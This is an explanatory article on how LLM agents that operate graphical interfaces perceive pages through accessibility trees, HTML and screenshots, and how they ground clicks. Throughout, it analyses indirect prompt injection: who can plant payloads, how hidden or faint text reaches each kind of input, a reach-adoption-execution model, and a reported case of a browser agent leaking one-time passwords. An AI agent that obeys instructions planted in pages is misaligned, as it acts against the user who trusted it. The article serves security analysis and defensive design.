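# Text, screenshot and combined inputs in LLM agents that operate graphical interfaces, and the attacks each input admits

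## How an agent sees and operates an interface

A GUI agent is a language-model system that carries out a user's task by reading the graphical interface of a website, desktop program or phone app and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A user types a request such as "order the cheapest kettle with good reviews", and the agent works through the shop's pages until it has placed the order or given up. The language model takes in only text and images, so other software has to convert the interface into one or the other, and then convert the model's output into real clicks. How that software converts the interface determines what the agent can perceive and which words written by strangers end up in its input.

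### The agent loop

Every GUI agent repeats the same cycle of observation, decision and action. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of working replica websites for testing web agents, describe it formally. At step t the agent picks an action a_t on the basis of the user's intent i, the current observation o_t, and all its earlier actions and observations. Writing π for the agent:

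a_t = π(i, o_t, a_1 … a_(t−1), o_1 … o_(t−1))

The website then moves from state s_t to state s_(t+1), and the agent receives a new observation. The agent never receives the state itself, and as *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, it can act only on information that its representation of the interface contains. The formula also keeps earlier observations in the input, which matters for security because a sentence the agent read on the third page can still affect what it does on the ninth.

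Commercial systems follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting the company's Claude models operate a desktop, describes a loop in which the developer's program sends Claude the task and Claude replies with requests to click at a point, type text or take a screenshot. Claude never connects to the computer directly. The program performs the requested actions and returns the results until Claude replies without requesting any. Claude can also request several actions in one batch, so it may click and type before it sees the screen again. It cannot see the screen between screenshots. *Developing a computer use model*, which Anthropic published when it launched the feature, compared this to a flipbook and warned that Claude could miss short-lived notifications.

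### One document, two views

When a browser loads a web page, it turns the page's code into the document object model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements, attributes and text. From the DOM, the browser produces the rendered page, which is the pixels a person sees, and the accessibility tree, which exists for screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud to blind users. Each object in the accessibility tree has a name, a description, a role (such as button, link or list) and a state (such as checked or collapsed), according to *Accessibility tree* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. Agent builders found that this tree, usually after some trimming, is also a convenient text description of a page for a language model.

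Web standards let developers make the rendered page and the accessibility tree differ on purpose. For example, a button that shows only a magnifying glass needs a spoken name, while a purely decorative image needs none. *Hiding and updating content*, a guide for web developers by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, describes ways to hide content from one view or both. The style setting "display: none" removes an element from both. Positioning text far off the edge of the screen removes it from the rendered page but keeps it in the tree, and developers commonly do this to give screen-reader users extra explanation. The attribute "aria-hidden" removes an element and everything inside it from the tree but leaves them visible on the page. Text hidden from both views can still re-enter the tree through another element. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* include a heading hidden with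 "display: none" that still supplies the name of a second heading.

Many mismatches are accidental. *Tactile* (2026) notes that real applications often expose accessibility trees that are incomplete, stale or misleading. Some applications put very little in the tree. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) observes that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface onto a single canvas element, so their individual controls do not appear in the DOM.

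Desktop and phone programs have no DOM, but their operating systems provide equivalent trees. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena et al., 2026) lists UI Automation on Windows, AccessibilityService on Android and a separate interface on macOS. Each has its own format, which is one reason agents that rely on trees take a lot of work to move between platforms.

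### Text, pixels or both

A text-only agent receives the accessibility tree or the page's HTML, a screenshot agent receives the rendered image, and a combined-input agent receives a screenshot and text describing the interface. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: images provide rich visual context, but models have difficulty locating elements in them precisely; text makes elements easier to locate by giving their roles and positions; and supplying both requires more computation.

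Research on web agents in 2023 focused mostly on text input. WebArena could present a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, but the language models of the time processed text much better than images. The best agent tested in WebArena, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

The products that followed worked from screenshots instead. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test of a model that operated a computer this way. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where the next-best system working from the screen scored 7.7%. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), released three months later, also worked from raw pixels and scored 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena.

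Fan et al. (2026), in *GUICrafter*, attribute the widespread shift to screenshots to the inconsistency and volatility of text representations. A simpler reason is that every program with a graphical interface can produce a screenshot. The benchmark in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) spans Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its software supports all three kinds of input, but the main experiments used screenshots alone because only screenshots were available on every platform. In those tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. The strongest models beat the human rate on Linux, but the best result on iOS was 33.5 points below it.

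Text input is still in use, though. OpenAI's current developer documentation describes one toolset for screenshots and mouse actions and another for reading page text and using a page's controls. For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic directs developers to a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. A security finding about any of the three architectures therefore still applies to systems people use.

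### Grounding

Once the agent has decided to put the kettle in the basket, it must turn that intention into an exact target. This step is called grounding, and agents commonly do it in one of two ways.

With element numbers, the software puts a number in front of every element in the text. In WebArena, the agent might read "[1582] Add to Cart" and reply "click [1582]". Zhou and colleagues describe this as a classification problem in which the model picks one of n elements. With coordinates, the model names a point on the image by its distance in pixels from the left and top edges. Anthropic had to train Claude specifically to count pixels, because it otherwise found it hard to give mouse commands. If the surrounding program shrinks the screenshot, it also has to scale the coordinates back up. For example, if it shrinks a display 2,560 pixels wide to a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, and Claude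 asks for a click at (512, 742), the program has to click at (1,024, 1,484) on the real screen.

Coordinates and element numbers fail in different ways. A coordinate can be slightly off and land on the neighbouring button, and Vardanyan reports agents repeatedly missing the right day in calendars whose cells are only 24 pixels wide. An element number identifies a control exactly, but the model chooses it by the name in the text, so a false name sends the click to the wrong control. Some combined-input agents use a hybrid called Set-of-Mark, which draws the numbers onto the screenshot. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* reports that in SeeAct, an earlier study of live websites, models often reasoned well about what to do but then failed to find the element, and that the best grounding method used the image and the page structure together.

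### Instructions written by strangers

Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attack that feeds malicious instructions to a model to make it override its prior directions or do something its user did not intend. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. The adversarial content is called the payload, and it can also be a deceptive interface element or a change to an image's pixels.

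The attack is possible because the user's request and the page's content enter the same model, which must infer which instructions to follow and can get this wrong. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands found on web pages or in images, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained Claude to resist such commands and runs separate classifiers on returned screenshots, but it still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data. Vardanyan recounts a 2025 demonstration in which the security team at Brave, a browser maker, attacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by hiding instructions in parts of a page that the user could not see. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

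An attacker does not need to own the website. On a typical shopping page, the shop controls the layout, but the seller writes the product's title and description and supplies the photographs, customers write the reviews, and advertisers fill frames with their own images and code. On a phone or desktop, other apps can also put notifications and windows on the screen. A reviewer can usually submit only plain text and cannot set its colour or accessibility attributes, while a seller with a richer editor, or an advertiser, may control both. An assessment of any attack should consider which of these people could have carried it out.

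*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) lists publishing content that an agent will retrieve among the powers attackers gain when a model becomes an agent. The survey calls each channel to the agent an entry point and all the channels together the attack surface. Most attacks in the research it covers worked without any access to the model's internals. An agent also can't simply refuse to read what strangers write. For example, one sample task in WebArena is to delete the reviews by a scammer named Yoke, which an agent can hardly do without looking at them.

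### Reach, adoption and execution

For an attack to succeed, three things have to happen in order. The payload has to enter the agent's input (reach). The agent has to take it up, by treating it as an instruction or believing what it asserts (adoption). Then the agent has to complete the harmful action (execution). Since each step requires the one before it, the chance of the whole is a product:

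P(compromise) = P(reach) × P(adoption given reach) × P(execution given adoption)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker posts a review containing a malicious instruction, and 100 agents go shopping. The review enters the input of 80 agents; the other 20 never open the reviews. Of those 80, 20 adopt the instruction, and 10 of them carry it out. The other 10 fail because they click the wrong thing or because the user refuses a confirmation. The attack's success rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, or one agent in ten.

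Changing the input would most directly affect the first factor. If the agent's view included the payload in only 20 of the 100 cases, and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 2.5%. In practice, other factors might often change too, because a model may treat the same sentence differently as text than as part of a picture. A single success rate cannot separate these effects.

Some experiments fix the first factor, reach, at 1. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses the accessibility tree as its standard input partly because this guarantees that the injected text appears in the agent's input exactly as written. The measured attack success rate therefore reflects only adoption and execution. Execution can vary independently of adoption. OpenAI trained its Computer-Using Agent to ask the user before it submits an order or sends an email, so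 an agent may fully adopt a malicious instruction and still do no harm if the user is paying attention.

An attack success rate measured per page can also understate the risk to an agent that visits many hostile pages. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank and email, and repeated exposure strengthens his argument. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of compromising the agent and the pages are independent trials, an agent that visits 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one compromise. The trials are probably not independent if the pages all carry the same payload and the agent runs the same model, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

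### An example page

A shopping page for a kettle might contain four items. The first is a customer review in ordinary black text. The second is a button that shows only a picture of a basket and has an invisible accessibility label. The third is a line of text in a grey so close to the white background that few shoppers would notice it. The fourth is a photograph of the kettle next to its box, which has words printed on it.

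The button gets its label from an attribute called "aria-label". MDN's *aria-label* explains that browsers do not display this text outside assistive technologies, and that in practice the attribute works mainly on interactive elements and images. The label therefore does not appear in a screenshot. A screenshot does show the words on the box in the photograph, but the tree lists the photograph as an image named by its alternative text, which includes those words only if its writer typed them out.

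The tree contains the faint line's characters whatever their colour, but the screenshot shows the line only as a very slight difference between pixels, which a model may not detect. The line counts as visible under W3C's definition, because making it fully transparent would change at least some pixels. Even complete transparency would not remove it from the tree. A 2016 reply on WebAIM's e-mail list, a forum for accessibility specialists, confirms that screen readers announce text regardless of its opacity.

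| Item | Text-only agent (accessibility tree) | Screenshot agent | Combined-input agent (full tree and screenshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible review | Full text | Picture of the text | Both |
| Accessibility label on the button | Full text | Nothing; only the basket icon | Label and icon |
| Faint line | Full text, like any other | Barely distinguishable pixels | Full text and faint pixels |
| Product photograph | Alternative text, if any | The image, including words on the box | Alternative text and image |

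The table applies to an agent that has scrolled to all four items. A screenshot normally covers only the part of the page in the browser window, while a tree may cover the whole page, so a text-only agent may receive a review far down the page several steps before a screenshot agent does, or the screenshot agent may never receive it. The other entries depend on the details of each agent's design. An agent that reads raw HTML also receives code comments and text that "display: none" removes from both the screenshot and the tree. A text-only agent with a captioner, a separate model that describes images in words, gets some information about the photograph. A combined-input agent whose text lists only clickable elements would receive the button's label as text but would have to read the review and the faint line from the image.

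## Agents that read the interface as text

The software that turns an interface into text for an agent usually leaves out most of the interface. It does this in several steps, and each step can remove something the agent needs.

### From page to prompt

The software first collects the page's elements. BrowserGym, a research framework for web agents, requests the DOM and the accessibility tree from Chrome through the DevTools Protocol, Chrome's interface for debugging tools. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), the framework passes both on almost unaltered and leaves the filtering to the agent's developer.

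By this point the browser has assigned each element a role and a name. The role usually comes from the HTML tag, and the name from the element's text or an attribute such as "aria-label". Some elements also include other details. *Snapshot testing*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's browser-automation tool Playwright, gives examples in which a text box is listed with its current contents, a checkbox with its state, and a link with its destination address.

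The software then removes elements it treats as useless, gives the rest identifiers, and writes them out line by line, usually indented to show nesting. The table shows this for an invented fragment of the kettle page, roughly in BrowserGym's format and without filtering by visibility.

| HTML | Accessibility-tree text |
|---|---|
| `<h1>Steel kettle</h1>` | `[12] heading "Steel kettle"` |
| `<img src="k1.jpg" alt="Kettle and box">` | `[13] image "Kettle and box"` |
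| `<button class="basket" aria-label="Add to basket"></button>` | `[14] button "Add to basket"` |
| `<div class="heart" onclick="save()"></div>` | (no line) |
| `<p style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">Price includes tax.</p>` | `[16] StaticText "Price includes tax."` |
| `<p style="display:none">Sale starts Monday.</p>` | (no line) |
| `<!-- new photo due in May -->` | (no line) |
| `<p>Boils fast, but the lid sticks.</p>` | `[18] StaticText "Boils fast, but the lid sticks."` |

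The fourth row is a heart icon that saves the kettle to a wish list. Its developer built it from a generic element and gave it no label. BrowserGym removes generic elements that have no properties, so the agent can't know the heart exists, although a shopper can see and click it. The tax note, by contrast, sits far off the screen where a shopper can't see it, but in the tree it looks like any other sentence.

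BrowserGym gives each element a visibility ratio between 0 and 1, using a browser function that measures how much of the element overlaps the visible window. Removing every element with a ratio of 0 would filter out the tax note, but it would also filter out the customer review until the agent scrolls down to it. White text on a white background would still get through, because the function measures position and ignores colour. Other filters are narrower. The test for a change to Playwright's code, *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot*, uses a page of three buttons, the second of which has no width or height, and the resulting text lists only the first and third.

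Even a filtered tree can be too long. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a single tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and a page's raw HTML 1,000,000. Their software gradually shrinks the prompt until it fits, for example by dropping older steps or cutting the page off from the bottom. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, cap the input at 26,000 tokens and keep the latest view of the page. When the conversation grows too long, their software replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts.

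### A current tool

Playwright MCP lets a language model drive a browser through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes how it works. After most actions, the tool returns a new accessibility tree in which every element has a reference such as "e5". To tick a checkbox whose reference is "e10", the model requests a click on "e10". References expire when the page changes, and a request with an expired reference fails with an error that suggests taking a new snapshot. Elements inside an embedded frame get a prefix, as in "f1e12", so on a shop's page, text from an advertiser's frame can arrive in the same tree as the shop's own text.

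The model can request one branch of the tree, limit the depth, or search for a word and receive only the matching elements with a few lines around them, so it doesn't have to read the whole tree each time. A command-line version of the tool saves the tree to a file and gives the model a link. Another browser tool, agent-browser, can reduce the page to its buttons, links and input fields, and agent-browser's *Snapshots* recommends that setting.

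Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds screenshots and coordinate-based clicking for anything missing from the tree. Its documentation suggests this mode for canvas apps, maps, image editors, charts and custom controls without accessibility markup. In one example, a gear icon has no name in the tree, so the model takes a screenshot and clicks the gear. The settings panel that opens has proper labels, so the model can return to text.

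### Desktop programs and phones

Outside the browser, agents read the operating system's accessibility tree. On Android, an app developer can attach a "content description" to an icon, which serves the same purpose as "aria-label" on the web.

The builder also has to decide how much of the computer the agent reads. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a developer tool that prints the accessibility tree of one window on Windows, or of one process on macOS and Linux. A tree limited to one program would leave out a notification from another app, which a tree of the whole desktop might include.

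An agent that reads a browser through the operating system may receive a different accessibility tree from one that queries Chrome directly. Playwright's *Accessibility* notes that most of the browser's internal tree disappears either in the conversion to the operating system's format or in the screen reader.

Extracting trees can also be slow, and Ramineni and colleagues cite earlier work in which the delays added up over long tasks. Chromium reduces the wait by keeping a copy of the tree, updating it with every change, and using it to answer the operating system quickly, but other programs may not do this. Ramineni and colleagues propose a common server with an adapter for each platform, which would let an agent request part of a tree in one standard format. They haven't built it, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't speed up a slow accessibility interface or add labels that developers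 left out.

### What text gains and loses

Text gives the agent exact labels and targets. As a safeguard, the software used by Yin and colleagues rejects any identifier that is not on the current page. Text can also cover the whole page without scrolling, though Zhou and colleagues gave WebArena an option to restrict the text to the visible window so that it fits within models' input limits.

Agents that read the interface as text mainly lose the page's appearance. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the contents of images among what the DOM and the accessibility tree don't convey. In their example, an agent tries to press Google's search button while the menu of suggested searches covers it. The button is present in the text, so pressing it looks reasonable, and the agent learns that it is covered only from the error message.

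A text-only agent also depends on developers to label elements well. Ramineni and colleagues point out that unlabelled buttons and images are common even in applications that follow accessibility standards. These elements appear in the agent's input without a name or, like the heart icon, do not appear at all.

### HTML or accessibility tree

Researchers have generally tried to shorten the text because they believed irrelevant material distracts the model. In *Read More, Think More* (April 2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues tested whether this still helps. They used 330 tasks, ten versions of each of 33 types, from *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office work on the business platform ServiceNow. Fifteen model configurations attempted the tasks with the accessibility tree and again with HTML. Both times, they chose targets by element number and failed if they needed more than 15 steps.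 The HTML, which included layout information from the page's styles, averaged 56,653 tokens in the GPT-5.1 runs, compared with 6,720 for the tree.

| Model and setting | Tree: tasks completed (%) | HTML: tasks completed (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
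| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |

HTML improved results for five of the six proprietary-model configurations and worsened them for seven of the nine open-model configurations. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit from detail and weaker ones don't, using "proprietary" and "open" as stand-ins for strong and weak. Those stand-ins are imprecise. With the tree, the small open model gpt-oss-20b slightly outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their scores diverged only when they had to read HTML. The ability to handle very long inputs may therefore explain the results better than general capability. More reasoning also helped, as the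 two GPT-5.1 rows show.

HTML mostly helped with filtering lists, sorting lists and reading charts, and mostly hurt with filling in forms, searching a knowledge base and ordering from a catalogue. For GPT-5.1 at high effort, filtering alone added 8.8 points to the overall score, equivalent to about 29 of the 60 filtering tasks. Gpt-oss-20b lost 11.2 points on catalogue orders, equivalent to about 37 of the 90 tasks. The published breakdowns for two of the Qwen models do not add up to their overall results, so the evidence for this pattern among open models comes from the others.

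Enomoto and colleagues then counted the actions that the browser refused. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named many more elements that didn't exist, while GPT-5.1 did so hardly more often. All the models they examined had fewer clicks land on an overlapping element, and the stronger models improved most. This is probably because the HTML specified which elements sat on top of others, information that was missing in the Google example. The researchers did not test this explanation by rerunning the experiment without that information.

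Part of the gain from HTML comes from its formatting. The main comparison used tags for the HTML and indentation for the tree. When GPT-5.1 received both with tags, its advantage from HTML shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3. When Gemini received both with indentation, its advantage shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7. HTML still did better than the tree for both models and worse for the two gpt-oss models, but Gemini's gain in the table came more from the tags than from the extra content. All the tasks ran on one company's platform, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

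A tree uses far fewer tokens than HTML but not necessarily fewer than a screenshot, which also complicates a common argument for text. Playwright's documentation lists token use as low for snapshots and high for screenshots. But in the GPT-5.1 runs, adding a screenshot to the tree raised the average input only from 6,720 tokens to 7,446, so the screenshot took about a tenth as many tokens as the tree. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025), which proposes a way of shrinking the DOM, also describes images as taking relatively few tokens.

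### Grouping elements by purpose

A builder can reorganise the tree and show the agent only the parts it needs, instead of sending the whole tree or the whole HTML. In *Region4Web* (May 2026), Kwon and Lee first analysed recordings of people using 137 real websites. The pages had 2,473 DOM nodes on average, but the median number of actions on a page was six. Of the actions that stayed on the same page, 52.9% neither added nor removed elements. Sending the complete tree at every step therefore repeats a lot of text that the agent will never use.

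Region4Web divides the tree into "functional regions", groups of elements that serve one purpose, such as a search form or a product card. A small neural network works up from the bottom of the tree, deciding whether to merge or separate each parent and child. A small language model then writes two descriptions of each region, one of its purpose and one of what it currently contains and allows. Kwon and Lee trained both models on 45,147 regions that GPT-5 mini had identified and described in 2,052 web pages.

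A second component, PageDigest, shortens what the agent reads. When the agent arrives at a new page, its own language model reads the descriptions and picks the regions relevant to the task. The agent then sees those regions in full, and only a statement of each other region's purpose. While it stays on the page, it receives updates to this digest. If something seems to be missing, it can request the full version.

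On WebArena's tasks, PageDigest cut the average observation across four language models by 43%, from 6,437 tokens to 3,671, and raised the success rate by an average of 2.3 points. In a smaller test that separated the two components, GPT-5.1 completed 48.5% of 165 tasks with the ordinary tree, 50.3% with the regions alone and 53.9% with PageDigest. The regions alone lengthened the text from 5,410 tokens to 5,922 because their descriptions are added to the elements, so the saving comes from leaving regions out.

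Choosing the regions also uses tokens, as do requests to see everything, which occurred in 38.1% of tasks. With both included, the median token total for a whole task fell by 25%. The evidence that PageDigest improves decisions is weaker than the evidence that it shortens the text, because the accuracy gains are modest and uneven. The 5.4-point gain in the smaller test amounts to about nine tasks, and GPT-5.1 did worse with PageDigest on WebArena's forum and shop-administration sites.

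### Filtering decides whose words reach the model

A payload can affect a text-only agent only if it survives all the filtering and cutting. Every filtering or cutting rule therefore changes the probability that a payload reaches the model, whether or not the builder had security in mind. The table applies five possible rules to the kettle page.

| Rule | Text it removes | Text that still reaches the model |
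|---|---|---|
| Drop elements outside the visible window | The tax note, and reviews further down | Faint text, button labels |
| Keep only interactive elements | Reviews, product description | Names of buttons and links |
| Cut the page from the bottom | Reviews and anything else near the end | Product title, banners near the top |
| Keep only regions relevant to the task | Most advertisements and menus | Anything placed inside a relevant region |
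| Send the raw HTML | Nothing | Comments, hidden text, every attribute |

None of these rules separates trustworthy authors from untrustworthy ones. Keeping only interactive elements removes all the reviews, so the agent can no longer find the well-reviewed kettle the user wanted. Cutting from the bottom favours whoever can place text near the top, which on a shopping page is more likely to be an advertiser than a customer. Relevance is a better criterion. *FocusAgent* (2025) uses a small language model to pick out the lines that matter for the task. This more than halved the length of the text, and one variant also made banner and pop-up attacks less successful. But an attacker who knows the likely task can write text that looks relevant to it.

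Some rules add text that no shopper would see. Playwright includes the addresses of links. When an image has no name, Kwon and Lee use the address of the image file instead, so whoever names the file may be writing a line of the model's input. Their system, PageDigest, selects regions when the agent arrives but lists elements that appear later as a separate group, so a pop-up that opens two seconds after the page loads could reach the agent without passing through the selection. Kwon and Lee measured length and task success, and did not set out to test attacks.

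Filtering can also remove clues about who wrote what. Kwon and Lee observe that when BrowserGym deletes generic containers, grouped content collapses into a flat list. On the page, a box and a customer's name might set a review apart from the shop's own instructions. In the flattened text, the review and the instructions could be neighbouring lines that look alike. Kwon and Lee keep containers that hold two or more visible branches to help their model find regions of the page. This might also make it easier to tell authors apart.

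Dropping earlier views of the page would shorten the time a malicious review stays in the input, but Enomoto and colleagues found that including those views usually helped the agent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small thinking budget, adding the previous four views raised the success rate from 28.5% to 39.4%.

The results on HTML create the sharpest conflict between performance and security. A builder who follows them gives a strong model the full page source. Unless the software strips them out, this includes comments and hidden text that the accessibility tree would have excluded. If Enomoto and colleagues are right about why HTML helps, much of the benefit comes from layout information, which a builder could add to a filtered tree without the extra text. Playwright can already attach each element's position and size to its snapshots. The study did not test layout information separately,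 so it does not show how much of the 17.5-point gain such a tree would keep.

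## Agents that read screenshots

A screenshot shows an agent the layout that an accessibility tree omits, and it works even if developers have not labelled the controls. But the model has to find each control in the image and output its coordinates. Many of the errors specific to screenshot agents come from converting between the real screen, a downscaled copy of it and those coordinates.

### From screen to click

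The software first takes a screenshot. Some web agents capture only the visible part of the page, while Anthropic's computer use tool captures the full display, including any other open programs.

If a screenshot exceeds the model's size limits, software shrinks it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the limits for Claude models on the standard tier as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 patches in total, where a patch is 28 by 28 pixels. For most screenshots, the patch limit determines the final size. Anthropic's servers shrink ordinary images, but they reject oversized screenshots from the computer use tool, so the developer's program has to shrink those first.

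Each patch counts as one token. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns the patches into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the user's request. Anthropic advises developers to put the request before the image because this makes clicks more accurate.

*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of openly documented web agents from the Allen Institute for AI. At each step, a MolmoWeb agent writes a short thought followed by a command, such as a click at given x and y coordinates. The model generates the coordinates as text, like the rest of its output. When an agent chooses elements by number, software can reject a number that isn't on the page. But any point on the screen is a valid place to click, so wrong coordinates still produce a click.

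Finally, the program converts the coordinates to the real screen, performs the click and captures a new image. Old screenshots take up space in the model's context (roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens each for Claude), so many builders drop them. MolmoWeb's agents receive only the current screenshot and a written record of their last ten steps. Dropping an image doesn't necessarily remove its contents, because these agents sometimes copy information into their thoughts, which stay in the record. An instruction read from an image could persist in the same way. Anthropic advises against removing any earlier screenshots with its newest models, because doing so invalidates the reasoning that came after them.

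### A worked example

Suppose the kettle page fills a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The heart icon that saves the kettle to a wish list is 24 pixels wide, with its centre at (1200, 600), so it runs from x = 1188 to x = 1212. An icon of the same size, two pixels to its right, buys the kettle immediately. The delivery terms appear below in letters 10 pixels tall.

On Claude's standard tier, the screenshot shrinks to 1,456 by 819 pixels, which makes 52 columns and 30 rows of patches, or 1,560 tokens. This multiplies every length by 1,456 / 1,920 = 0.758. The letters are now 7.6 pixels tall and keep about 58% of their pixels, and the heart is 18 pixels wide, so it could fit inside a single patch. If a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels were shrunk to the same size, 10-pixel letters would be 3.8 pixels tall, barely enough to draw a digit.

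The heart's centre in the smaller image is (910, 455). If the model answers with exactly that, the program converts it back:

x = 910 × 1,920 / 1,456 = 1,200

y = 455 × 1,080 / 819 = 600

Suppose the model answers (922, 455), an error of 12 pixels, or less than half a patch. Scaling the coordinates back up increases the error to about 16 pixels, so the click lands at x = 1,216, on the icon for buying the kettle.

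Mistakes in the program can cause much larger errors than this. If it doesn't scale the coordinates back to the screen's size, it clicks at (910, 455) on the real screen, 290 pixels too far left and 145 too high. If it uses 1,568 pixels, the limit for the longer side, as the image's width, it misses by 86 pixels horizontally. On Macs, the captured image often has twice the resolution of the coordinates used for clicks, another problem that Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes as common.

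Sending a larger image helps but uses more tokens. On Anthropic's high-resolution tier, a 1,920-by-1,080 screenshot fits without shrinking but uses 2,691 tokens instead of 1,560. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because it improves click accuracy. Anthropic's tool also has a zoom action, which returns one region of the screen at full resolution so that Claude can read small text. Alternatively, a developer can set the display to 1,280 by 720, which Anthropic suggests for general desktop work. Screenshots then don't need shrinking, but less of the page fits on the screen, so the agent has to scroll more.

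### Learning where to click

In October 2024, when Anthropic released its first model for operating computers, the software developer Simon Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had been unable to give coordinates on a screenshot. The large companies have published little about how they trained later models to do this, while MolmoWeb's documentation is much fuller.

Gupta and colleagues used accessibility trees to create more than 7 million training pairs, each matching a description of an element in a screenshot to a correct click point. An agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash browsed websites by reading each page's tree, while software saved a screenshot at every step. For each clickable element, the researchers generated a description from its name and role, using either a template or GPT-5. They then chose a random point inside the element's box, usually near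 the centre, so that the model wouldn't learn to aim only at exact centres. They also trained the model on 2.2 million questions and answers to teach it to read text in screenshots and recognise what controls do.

The researchers taught the model complete tasks using recordings of websites in use, training it to predict each recorded action from the screenshot. When a recording came from an agent that chose elements by number, software first converted each number into coordinates. Automated recordings made up about 57% of the training mix, and recordings of people about 23%.

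The automated recordings were also better training data. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on 2,700 automated recordings and another on 2,700 recordings of people doing the same tasks. The first model completed 53.0% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, and the second completed 35.4%. The researchers suggest that people explore and take detours, while an agent with access to the tree takes a more direct route.

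MolmoWeb therefore doesn't need an accessibility tree when it runs, but its training depended heavily on them. Anything missing from the trees, such as the unlabelled heart icon, would also be missing from the 7 million pairs. The human recordings could fill part of this gap, since people click on whatever they can see.

Researchers measure grounding by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction and checking whether its click lands on the right element. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes two such tests. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and websites, and ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 examples from high-resolution screenshots of 23 professional applications. On ScreenSpot-V2, the smaller MolmoWeb agent scored 89.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. An agent can often see from the next screenshot that it missed, and try again. If it couldn't recover from any miss,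 89.5% accuracy would give it only a 33% chance of completing a task of ten clicks. MolmoWeb's agents sometimes click the same wrong place repeatedly. Adding some randomness to the model's choices helped it escape these loops and raised its WebVoyager score from 61.4% to 68.5%.

Professional software is harder, mainly because of its icons. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) trained a model on recordings with screens made by an image generator, which raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 31.7% to 57.1%. After training, the model located 72.0% of text targets but only 32.9% of icons. Text is easier to locate because a model can match a word in the instruction, such as "Export", to the same word on the screen, while locating an icon requires recognizing what the icon means.

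Imitation is now often only the first stage of training. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes a screenshot agent that first learned from recordings and then practised in live computer environments. After each attempt, a program checked the computer's final state to determine whether the task was done. Training then compared several attempts at the same task and made the decisions from the better ones more likely. The 27-billion-parameter version completed 77.0% of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, compared with 52.5% for the model it started from. These scores combine clicking, planning and recovery from errors, so they do not show how much each contributed to the gain.

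### Current products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that work from screenshots, but each company's tool handles coordinates differently. Google's *Computer use* covers Gemini 4 and the Gemini 3 series, which place every click on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid whatever the screen size. On the kettle screen, one step of that grid is 1.92 pixels wide, so rounding alone would hardly ever cause a miss. Google previously offered computer use in a separate model and built it into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

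The table gives the heart icon's centre in each format, together with any text about the page that arrives with the screenshot.

| System | Unit of the coordinates | Heart icon's centre | Accompanying page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | Pixels of the shrunken screenshot | (910, 455) | None |
| OpenAI's computer tool | Pixels of the original screenshot | (1200, 600) | None |
| Gemini | Grid from 0 to 1,000 | (625, 556) | Page address |
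| MolmoWeb | Grid from 0 to 100, with two decimals | (62.50, 55.56) | Page address and title |
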